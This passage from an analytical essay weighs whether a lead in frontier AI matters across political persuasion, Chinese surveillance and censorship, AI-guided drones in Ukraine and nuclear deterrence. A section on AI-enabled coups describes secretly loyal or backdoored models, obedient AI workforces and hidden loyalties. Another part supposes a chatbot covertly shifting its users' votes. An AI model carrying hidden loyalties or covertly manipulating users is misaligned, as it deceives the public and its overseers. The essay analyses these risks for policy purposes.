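Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. If the models did as well as in the minimum wage experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would win over about 284 of them, and Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models, about 182. If the campaign using Grok got twice as many people to reply, it would win over about 364, more than Claude would with the original 1,700. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach matters more for online content in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people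 as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

Reaching people also accounts for much of the cost. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, counted the cost of both getting people into a conversation and convincing them. Simon gives their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by the usual methods. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the low price of running a chatbot might suggest.

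Tadepalli found no sign that AI had affected the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertisements, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since most of the money went to advertisements and a national swing could easily hide a small effect.

Trust may limit AI persuasion too. Participants in the June study didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before talking to it. The researchers estimate that this made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues, while a simple label made little difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning that people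 can instruct chatbots to persuade offers some protection. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most experiments leave out whether voters consider AI outreach legitimate. If voters resent a campaign for using a chatbot, the campaign could lose more support than it would gain from a better model.

### When both campaigns have AI

A ten-point effect in an experiment is the effect of an argument that nobody answers. In a real campaign, the other side replies, probably with its own AI. The election study had chatbots for both sides (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026), but each participant talked to only one.

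Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to a two-sided test. They had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and both kinds of argument were persuasive. A correction then reversed the effect among people who had heard the case for a conspiracy. But the correction came last and relied on true information, and neither party can count on having those advantages in an argument about taxes.

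One of the strongest models in that study, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. So a campaign with access to the best model may still be unable to use it, if the company that makes the model won't let it argue the campaign's position. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides have equal access to AI, power could shift to its suppliers for this reason. A supplier also has the reach that campaigns lack. If half the electorate used one chatbot and it covertly moved its users by 1 point, as in Kalla's experiment, the whole electorate would move by half a point, enough to decide a very close referendum. To do this, the company would need a popular chatbot more than the best model.

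No published experiment has had two models of unequal quality compete for the same voters. If one model's effect simply subtracts from the other's, a campaign whose model had ten times the training compute would come out 1.6 points ahead among people who talked to both chatbots. With a response rate of 1.7 percent, that is about 0.03 points across everyone the campaigns texted. But voters who hear both cases might compare them and side with the stronger, and then a small difference in quality could decide many votes. They might also distrust both chatbots and follow a friend's advice. The existing experiments also do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up over a long campaign, or whether a model that moves opinions on policy would move votes as much.

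## Surveillance, censorship and coups inside a country

Unlike a political campaign, a government can use its police to silence or frighten its opponents. To do that, it has to find out who they are and what they are saying, which once took huge numbers of informers, patrols and clerks. AI now does much of this work, especially in China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites an estimate of 600 million cameras in China's Skynet surveillance network alone.

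### How AI replaces watchers

Face recognition replaces officers who watch the street. Software converts each face on camera into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces of people the police are looking for, so an officer only has to check the matches. Data fusion connects the records of different agencies, so the police can look up a person's face, phone and car in one search. Automated censorship scans posts and messages as people send them, deletes those that clearly break the rules and passes doubtful ones to a human.

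Ryan and colleagues describe how Chinese cities combine such tools in "city brains". The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2023, a town in the district ordered software to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. In 2020, a similar system in Hangzhou matched a man in the street with a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, according to a police newspaper.

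These systems save work only above a certain accuracy. A city's cameras might scan a million faces a day, 100 of which belong to wanted people. The software recognises 90 of the 100 but also wrongly matches some of the other faces. An officer needs ten minutes to check a match, so one officer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift.

| Innocent people wrongly matched | Matches to check per day | Officers needed |
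|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,100 | 210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 190 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2 |

The second system frees more than 200 officers compared with the first. The third makes a tenth as many mistakes as the second but frees only two more officers. These numbers are invented, but any search for a few people in a large crowd works this way.

A government that doesn't mind harassing innocent people can use less accurate surveillance tools. In Xinjiang, where the state has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, early versions of a police data system wrongly classed some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it without question. Such mistakes are terrible for the people concerned, but they may add to the fear that keeps others quiet.

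### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The most careful statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an economics paper about face recognition in China. The researchers counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They also found 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies hired face recognition companies, out of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

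Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. The paper estimates that about 18 extra events of unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) led to about 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. (These are increases of one standard deviation in unrest and 0.2 standard deviations in purchases.) The average prefecture had only 2.4 events in a quarter, so a few places with a lot of unrest probably had a large influence on this estimate.

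It is harder to tell whether the AI worked. Police bought it where they had seen trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which no police force can choose. A storm may keep protesters at home, for example, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. From 18 kinds of weather measurement, a statistical program picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then checked whether this weather had a smaller effect in places where the police already had more AI. Leaving out the other terms, their estimate was

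change in unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

where W is how favourable the weather was to unrest and A is how much AI the police had bought, both in standard deviations from the average. With an average amount of AI, one standard deviation of favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference.

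The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from almost nothing to about half, but it passed several checks. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. Allowing for past police hiring also hardly changed the estimate. The unrest figures come from the news, so a protest that police kept out of the news would look like one they had prevented. Beraja and colleagues consider this unlikely, because censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone and the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

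Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of their new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is fairly direct evidence that AI replaced some of the people who did surveillance. But the researchers say they are not claiming that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and their data end before police had useful language models.

### Language models in policing and censorship

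Language models can to some extent read a case file or understand a joke, which face recognition can't, and Chinese officials adopted them quickly. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain was using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model then one to four months behind the best closed ones. Many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. Prosecutors who want to be more lenient than the recommendation have to explain why and get approval, so the system also limits their discretion. In Anhui province, a system for common offences such as theft reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing cases by 50 to 70 percent.

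Most of these figures come from the police, the courts or their suppliers. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that officials and companies have a motive to exaggerate, and they think city brains are at an early stage of using generative AI. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for their study. Some of the sales claims are hard to believe. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that companies at a police trade fair in Beijing presented cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation.

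The evidence on censorship is better, because companies advertise for the human reviewers they still need. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI systems that scan text, images and video and can delete forbidden material within seconds. ASPI's team read more than 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, who judge satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. Most paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month. The reviewers also report the software's mistakes, which helps engineers improve it.

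At such wages, a better model saves little. If one reviewer can judge 2,000 posts a day, a platform with 100 million daily posts would need 50,000 reviewers without AI, at about $32 million a month. With a model that handles 99 percent of posts without human review, it would need 500 reviewers, at about $315,000 a month. A better model that handles 99.5 percent would save about another $160,000 a month, a small sum for a large company.

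Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, is more hopeful that these systems have limits. His *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. The more strictly a government suppresses speech, the fewer examples of dissent remain for training a model to recognise it. People who still want to speak invent puns and euphemisms. Posts from foreign sites could fill part of the gap, but people there don't use the same codes. In 2022, protesters against China's Covid rules held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a filter to detect.

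Censorship is therefore partly a contest between the censor and people who keep inventing new codes, and a better model might learn a new code sooner. But the censor doesn't have to catch every code. A code obscure enough to get past the software will also puzzle most readers, and once a code becomes popular, human reviewers learn it too. Censors can react quickly. In September 2025, after a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality, a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a private joke about it, and the colleague never received it.

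Chinese models do fall short in some languages. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models could not effectively monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, because companies have little reason to train models for such small markets. The state is now paying for special models, and a law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in July 2026 gives it another reason to do so. The law even forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce such a law. The systems of 2025 were not yet capable of this. To develop systems that are, the government needs recordings and texts in those languages more than it needs the world's best general model.

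### Why a weaker model can be enough

Domestic control may depend mainly on an AI system's absolute capability. A state preparing for war has to worry about an enemy with a better model, but a ruler's opponents at home are citizens without cameras, police databases or prisons. The ruler's system only has to identify people, sort the dangerous from the harmless and deter enough of them, at a price the state can afford. A better American model doesn't make a Chinese camera worse at recognising faces. If this argument is right, being three months or even two years behind the frontier matters little once a system is good enough.

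This weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting to keep China behind, which is its fear of automated repression. The one-to-two-year lead the company wants would delay new tools but not take away the ones Chinese police already have. Anthropic could reply that future models may cross further thresholds, for example by becoming able to follow every conversation in the country and predict who will organise a protest. The lead would then spare people that kind of control for a year or two, but it wouldn't prevent it.

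Governments that can't build such systems can buy them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, mostly involving face recognition. The sellers were in 36 countries and the buyers in 136. China made 250 of the sales and the US 215. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, though the researchers knew the price of only about one sale in 20.

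China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. American AI exports had no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese AI in years of unrest, but not more of China's other advanced technology. An earlier version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* found that countries with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy from China.

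China is not the only supplier, however. On average, an autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 purchases over the period, with 2.2 from China, 0.8 from the US and 5.5 from elsewhere. A government that lost access to Chinese systems would therefore probably find another seller.

The sales show that governments far from the frontier of AI could buy this technology years ago. They don't prove that the buyers used it against their opponents, since police also use face recognition to catch thieves, or that it worked as well as it did in China, where police have more data and cameras. China also exports censorship systems. Law cites leaked documents about systems in which AI marks certain users as suspicious and human analysts decide what to do about them.

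### What could weaken the state's control

Citizens also use AI, and more than 500 million people in China had done so by the middle of 2026, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). The Ministry of State Security worries that AI could threaten the party's rule by cheaply producing masses of persuasive posts that look human. The government also decides which models reach the public. Under a national standard, companies have to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political ones. Someone with the right hardware can run an uncensored open-weight model in private, but would still need to publish its output on platforms that censor posts. A better model would probably not help much, because model quality made little difference in the persuasion experiments.

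Encryption protects the content of a message but doesn't hide a person walking to a protest. During the protests of 2022, police traced people who had covered their faces, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Anonymity tools also have limits. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web with the help of AI tools* that researchers with links to the police have collected material from the Chinese-language dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, and built AI tools to classify it. Reading this material helps the police decide where to look, though it doesn't reveal who wrote it.

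Foreign governments are a more serious problem for the ruler, and relative capability matters again once they get involved. A city brain is a valuable target because it combines data that was once spread across many separate offices. The Zero Energy test suggests that an intelligence agency with the best hacking model might be able to steal the data, delete the names of wanted people or shut the system down. The defender needs models good enough to find the same weaknesses first.

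Better models may also help with parts of the state's own work. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government from misusing its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The operators may have found Claude better than Chinese models, or merely convenient. Either way, they could use one of the world's best models although their country hadn't built it.

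The greatest limit on surveillance is that it depends on police to make arrests. The Hangzhou system found the fugitive, but officers had to go and get him. Surveillance works best when few people dare to protest, because the police can then visit each of them. If a million people protest at once, the police can't detain them all, though the software may recognise everyone. If officers refuse to act, more accurate recognition won't help the ruler.

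AI hasn't removed the problems of running a large state either. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, describe AI as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy. Xi has centralised authority over internal security under himself, but the bureaucracy that carries out his orders is still fragmented. AI platforms give the leadership a better view of it without reorganising it, though they may also create new vulnerabilities. It is also unclear whether AI has made control much cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on keeping order in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion, and he knows of no clear evidence that AI has significantly reduced the cost since then.

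### Coups without soldiers

A ruler's dependence on other people also protects countries against coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. Even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might not need anyone else's consent to seize power. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and established democracies are at risk too.

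Suppose a coup needs 20 military units and government offices to obey, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12 percent. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 59 percent. In practice, soldiers watch what others do, so one refusal can set off many more. That gives plotters even more reason to replace the units most likely to refuse.

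The report is mainly about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three ways such AI could make a coup easier. A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to him alone, for example by ordering that military robots obey only his commands. A developer could secretly train a model to serve him, then wait until the army and the ministries depend on it. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to gain influence until they can take over.

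All of these routes require AI good enough to do the job, but they differ in whether they also require exclusive access or a lead. Exclusive access means that nobody outside the group can use a comparable system, and a lead means that the group's system is better than any its opponents have. The table gives a rough judgement of what each route needs.

| Route | Minimum capability | Exclusive access | Lead over those who resist |
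|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal AI workforce | Yes | No | No, if it controls most of the weapons |
| Secretly loyal AI | Yes | No | Only over those who inspect it |
| AI that only a few people can use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A second-best AI can become capable enough to replace the people a coup would otherwise need, though later than the best one. Routine office work and guard duty may require much less than superhuman ability, so AI might replace clerks and guards before it can design new weapons. To replace soldiers, however, coup plotters also need large numbers of armed machines, and a better model can't substitute for the factories that build them.

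Exclusive access is harder with a second-best system, because the plotters must also keep the best one from everyone else. A head of state could do this within one country by blocking foreign models and reserving the strongest domestic one for the government. A few people at the second-ranked developer might also control an unreleased model better than any the public can use. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat concentration of power within a leading AI project separately from concentration between projects.

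Whether a second-best system gives its owner a lead depends on what AI the people who would resist have. If the army, the courts and the opposition have no useful AI, a model a year behind the frontier may still put its owner far ahead of them. In the US, where several companies have nearly equal models, the owner of the second-best model would have no lead over opponents who used the best.

A plotter who wants an openly loyal AI workforce may even be better off with a weaker, open-weight model. The company behind a leading closed model can train it to refuse illegal orders and can cut off a customer who misuses it, but the maker of an open-weight model can't enforce either safeguard once someone has downloaded it. The model would only need to be good enough to run the machines and offices that the coup depends on.

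The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose also address different routes to a coup. Sharing frontier systems with several institutions would end a small group's exclusive access and its lead, but it wouldn't stop a president who already commands an obedient robot army. Preventing that coup would take rules about whose orders the robots follow, and people able to enforce them. Finding secret loyalties requires inspections. The report also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model can't control them all. A parliament could use a second-best model from another company to inspect the army's AI for hidden loyalties. For that purpose, the model's independence from the plotters would matter more than whether it was the best.

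## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens rarely faces opponents with a better system, but an army at war might. The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what AI adds to fighting. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties near the front line. Many drones now steer themselves into their targets using AI models that are tiny compared with frontier models.

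### How a drone steers itself

The typical attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that costs about $1,200 and explodes on impact. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer cuts the radio link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control in the last few seconds, when steering matters most.

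With AI guidance, the pilot selects the target on the screen while the radio link still works. A small computer on the drone then takes over, tracking the target from one camera image to the next and correcting the drone's course as the target moves. The drone no longer needs a signal, so jamming can't stop it. RBC-Ukraine reports that one Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, steers for the last 400 to 500 metres. It can therefore take over before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer.

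Such narrow tasks need little processing power or memory, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington. Some of the models are very simple. Russia's Molniya drone just follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, and can't tell a tank from a van.

### What the hit rates show

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote in 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington. She reports that AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a hit takes an average of nearly seven drones without AI guidance and about 1.3 with it.

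Bondar's figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers, not from counts of launches and hits. Several interviewees agreed on the figures, but the makers have products to sell. Pilots also told her that the best of them succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI, so guidance helps experts much less than beginners.

Other figures point in the same direction but are no more reliable. In *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, Litnarovych reports the manufacturer's claim that the TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that all of the first ten test launches hit their targets. Ten hits in a row are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 74 percent, and hitting a target is easier in a test than in battle.

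Early AI-guided drones often failed. ISW (2025) describes a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle in January 2024 and then turned away at the last moment. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

Most of the evidence from 2026 is about how widely armies use the technology. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for mid-range drones, which attack supply routes far behind the front. According to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, a mid-range model with AI guidance, in three months. In all of 2024, it ordered only about 10,000 AI-guided drones of all kinds,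 out of nearly 2 million drones. An army short of money probably wouldn't expand its use this much if the guidance didn't work, but the expansion doesn't confirm the 70–80 percent figure.

*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) gives a higher baseline than Bondar, citing Ukrainian sources that put the effectiveness of ordinary FPV drones at 20 to 50 percent. If guided drones succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time, guidance multiplies the success rate by 1.4 to 4. A hit may not disable the target. In Ukrainian special forces data described in the paper, disabling a heavily protected vehicle took 10 to 15 FPV drones on average.

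Guidance doesn't help a drone that the enemy shoots down on the way. Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели* ("86% of drones reach the target"), a July 2026 report on a Ukrainian unit, gives that figure for mid-range drones. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises research by RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that only about 10 percent of Ukrainian strike drones get through to well-defended sites. The figures cover different drones and targets, and reaching a target isn't the same as hitting it, but they suggest that air defences can matter more than the quality of the guidance.

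### Why a frontier model doesn't help in the last seconds

Suppose that jamming cuts the link in 60 percent of attacks, and that pilots hit the target 40 percent of the time when the link holds. Pilots then hit the target in 16 percent of all attacks. Suppose also that a small model on the drone, which needs no link, hits the target in 75 percent of attacks. A frontier model in a data centre could steer the drone only when the link holds, so even if it never missed, it would hit the target in 40 percent of attacks.

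These invented numbers illustrate a real limitation. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, writes for the Modern War Institute that a brilliant model in a Virginia data centre is irrelevant in battle if it can't run on the hardware in the field. The Cipher Brief points out that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives the military access to its models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons.

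This is a threshold effect, and returns diminish past the threshold. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 30 percent cuts the number of drones needed per hit from 6.7 to 3.3, while raising it from 75 to 90 percent cuts the number only from 1.3 to 1.1.

Better onboard models could still cross further thresholds. Today's guidance usually hits a tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weakest. Choosing a target without a human is harder still. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has probably already used a drone that does this, the V2U. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. A better model might have distinguished civilians from soldiers, if its makers had wanted it to. Some of this progress will reach drones with a delay.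 Dotterrer estimates that frontier capabilities become available on consumer hardware within about a year.

### Where a stronger model could help

Headquarters far from the front can use data centres, so a frontier model is more useful there, for example in planning missions. A Ukrainian long-range drone may follow a route of more than 1,000 points to avoid Russian air defences. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with minute-by-minute instructions. A strong model could help draft and check many more such plans, but it would still need up-to-date satellite images and radar data.

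In intelligence, AI already does 99 percent of the work of extracting information from sound and text, according to CSIS. A better model can't save much more labour there, though it might detect things that a weaker one misses. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, finds that AI's main value has been to shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it. The study rates software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons as more important than the performance of any single weapon.

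Stronger models could also help engineers design drones and retrain guidance software when the enemy changes its camouflage. They could predict which units will run short of drones or spare parts. A model with advanced hacking skills might be able to extract the encrypted guidance software from captured drones. These uses are plausible, but no public data compares a frontier model with a slightly older one on these tasks.

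### Lanchester's square law

Russia has more soldiers and conventional weapons than Ukraine, which relies on better technology to make up for this. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better a smaller force has to be. His square law is

fighting strength = quality × numbers²

Quality here means how quickly one fighter destroys enemy fighters. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

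Suppose 1,000 fighters face 2,000. The smaller force needs four times the quality to match the larger one, because 4 × 1,000² = 1 × 2,000². If each fighter in the larger force has a 1 percent chance per hour of destroying an enemy, each fighter in the smaller force needs a 4 percent chance. In the first hour, the larger force then destroys 20 of 1,000 enemies, and the smaller force destroys 40 of 2,000. Both lose 2 percent, so neither gains an advantage. If the smaller force were only twice as good, the larger one would destroy it and still have about 1,400 fighters left.

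The law assumes that every fighter can find and attack every enemy, and that survivors immediately switch to a new target after each kill. It also assumes that each side's quality stays constant and that neither side gets reinforcements. In Ukraine, troops hide and spread out, factories keep supplying new drones, and both sides change their technology every few months.

An attack drone is also more like a bullet than a soldier, because it can be used only once. The number of hits is the number of drones multiplied by the hit rate. If 10,000 drones hit 75 percent of the time, they score 7,500 hits, as many as 50,000 drones that hit 15 percent of the time. Guidance that makes each drone five times as accurate therefore makes up for a fivefold shortage of drones. Under Lanchester's square law, it would make up for a shortage of only about 2.2 times. Quality can thus matter more for single-use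 drones than the law suggests.

An army can make up for less accurate drones by using more of them, much as a developer can run more copies of a weaker model, but it has to manufacture and deliver every drone. *Modeling the Lethality* compares simple FPV drones with advanced loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. To disable 450 armoured vehicles under unfavourable conditions, a brigade would need about 3,200 of the simple drones at a total of €3.2 million, or about 1,000 of the advanced ones at €35.8 million. These figures depend on probabilities that the author estimated. The cheap drones suit Ukraine, which can resupply its troops by road, but marines on a remote island might not be able to transport three times as many.

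AI guidance is cheap enough that Ukraine can have better drones without having many fewer of them. The TFL-1 costs $50 to $100 per drone, according to CSIS. That adds 4 to 8 percent to the price of a $1,200 drone.

### How quickly the other side responds

Neither side has kept a technical advantage for long. The table lists examples from Axe, from Kostiuk and colleagues, and from three news reports: The Strategist, Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), and Altman's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (2026).

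| Problem | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the radio links of drones | Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables | 2024 |
| Jamming still stops radio-controlled FPV drones | Large-scale use of AI guidance by Ukraine | 2025 |
| Russia loses access to Starlink satellite internet | Russian drones that relay signals to one another | 2026 |
| Ukraine jams Russian guided bombs | Better satellite navigation in the bombs | 2026 |
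| Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones shoot down Russian attack drones | Jet-powered drones that fly faster and higher | 2026 |
| Russia's jet drones outrun the cheap interceptors | Faster interceptors with AI guidance | 2026 |

According to Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026), Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of Russia's jet drones by late September. President Zelenskyy said that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend heavily on more of them in 2027, and Zoria puts the sum at $12 billion. Ukraine's defence minister reported in June that another AI interceptor had gone from prototype to successful combat use in less than a year and automated 95 percent of the engagement (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*, 2026).

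Russia has adapted just as quickly. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, so an operator could still contact them. Those from October and November had none, so there was no link to jam. CSIS reports that each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Encrypted software takes longer to copy, but engineers can often build something similar from free image-recognition programs.

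Simpler drones have sometimes been used more widely than more sophisticated ones. Russia's Molniya initially cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. These figures count launches rather than hits, but they show that the Molniya was the drone Russia could afford to use in large numbers.

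### Adoption and production against the best model

Dotterrer argues that the advantage will go to the country that puts AI into use fastest, because the ideas behind the best models spread within weeks or months. The Cipher Brief describes an American lead of three to six months as almost meaningless for the military, since armed forces need years to adopt AI. Ukraine has sometimes adopted it in less than a year, but under the pressure of an invasion.

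Slow adoption can cancel a lead. Suppose one country gets a new model four months before its rival gets an equally good one. If the first country's army takes 12 months to put the model to use and the rival's takes six, the rival will be using its model two months earlier. If the first country's army needs only one month, it will have the advantage for nine months.

Russia has largely stayed out of the race to build frontier models and instead adapts Western and Chinese open-weight models, yet it has kept up with many of Ukraine's advances in drones. The US has the best models, but by June it had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones ordered under a Pentagon programme for cheap drones. Ukraine made about 4 million drones and other robotic systems in 2025, according to Horowitz and colleagues. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister says the country could make 20 million a year if its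 allies paid for them, compared with an expected 5 to 6 million in 2026. For Ukraine to make 20 million without more money, better AI would have to cut the cost of each drone to a third to a quarter of what it is now.

In May 2026, Russia had its first monthly net loss of territory in years as Ukraine stepped up its mid-range drone attacks, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Axe thinks AI guidance may make these attacks decisive. But Ukraine was also building more drones, and Russia had lost access to Starlink, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to Russia's loss.

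The best reply to Dotterrer is that a large enough lead in AI could also speed up adoption and production. Frontier models could write guidance software, design drones that are easier to build, find faults in factories and train soldiers. If AI did most of this work, an army might respond to a new countermeasure in days, before its enemy had made many copies. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in a decade depends on something like this speedup.

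The physical steps limit how much time AI can save. If a new drone takes 12 months to reach the front, and design and software take three of those, AI that did both instantly would still leave nine months of testing, manufacturing and training. A much larger gain would require AI that also shortens those steps, for example by running automated factories. A software update for drones already at the front can avoid most of the delay, so a lead in AI is worth more for updates than for new drones.

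The war doesn't test this reply, because neither side has AI that can run most of its research and production. The war does suggest that a lead of a few months gives little military advantage by itself when the side with the weaker model can still use it to guide drones and can build them in large numbers. A lead of several years might be enough to win a conventional war, though perhaps not to force a nuclear-armed state to surrender.

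## Nuclear deterrence against a rival with better AI

A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. A rival's better AI would overcome this deterrent only if it made the threat empty. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the advantage won it less than one might expect.

### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Japan surrendered within days, though historians dispute how much the bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war each contributed. For the next four years no other country had the bomb. The monopoly reassured Western Europeans, who faced Soviet troops that far outnumbered American ones, and it made the American promise of protection more credible when NATO was founded in 1949.

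The United States got much less from the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It then installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade continued for nearly a year while Western aircraft supplied the city with food and coal.

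Part of the explanation is that the US had few bombs, only nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. They could have wrecked many Soviet cities but might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that American leaders also did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Nor did they want to start another war.

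The US nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The lead had lasted 49 months, several times longer than any current estimate of the American lead over China in AI. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the Soviet test on paper filters, but some senior officials still doubted the evidence. An AI breakthrough would leave no such traces, so a rival might not notice it for some time.

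### How a weaker state can resist a stronger one

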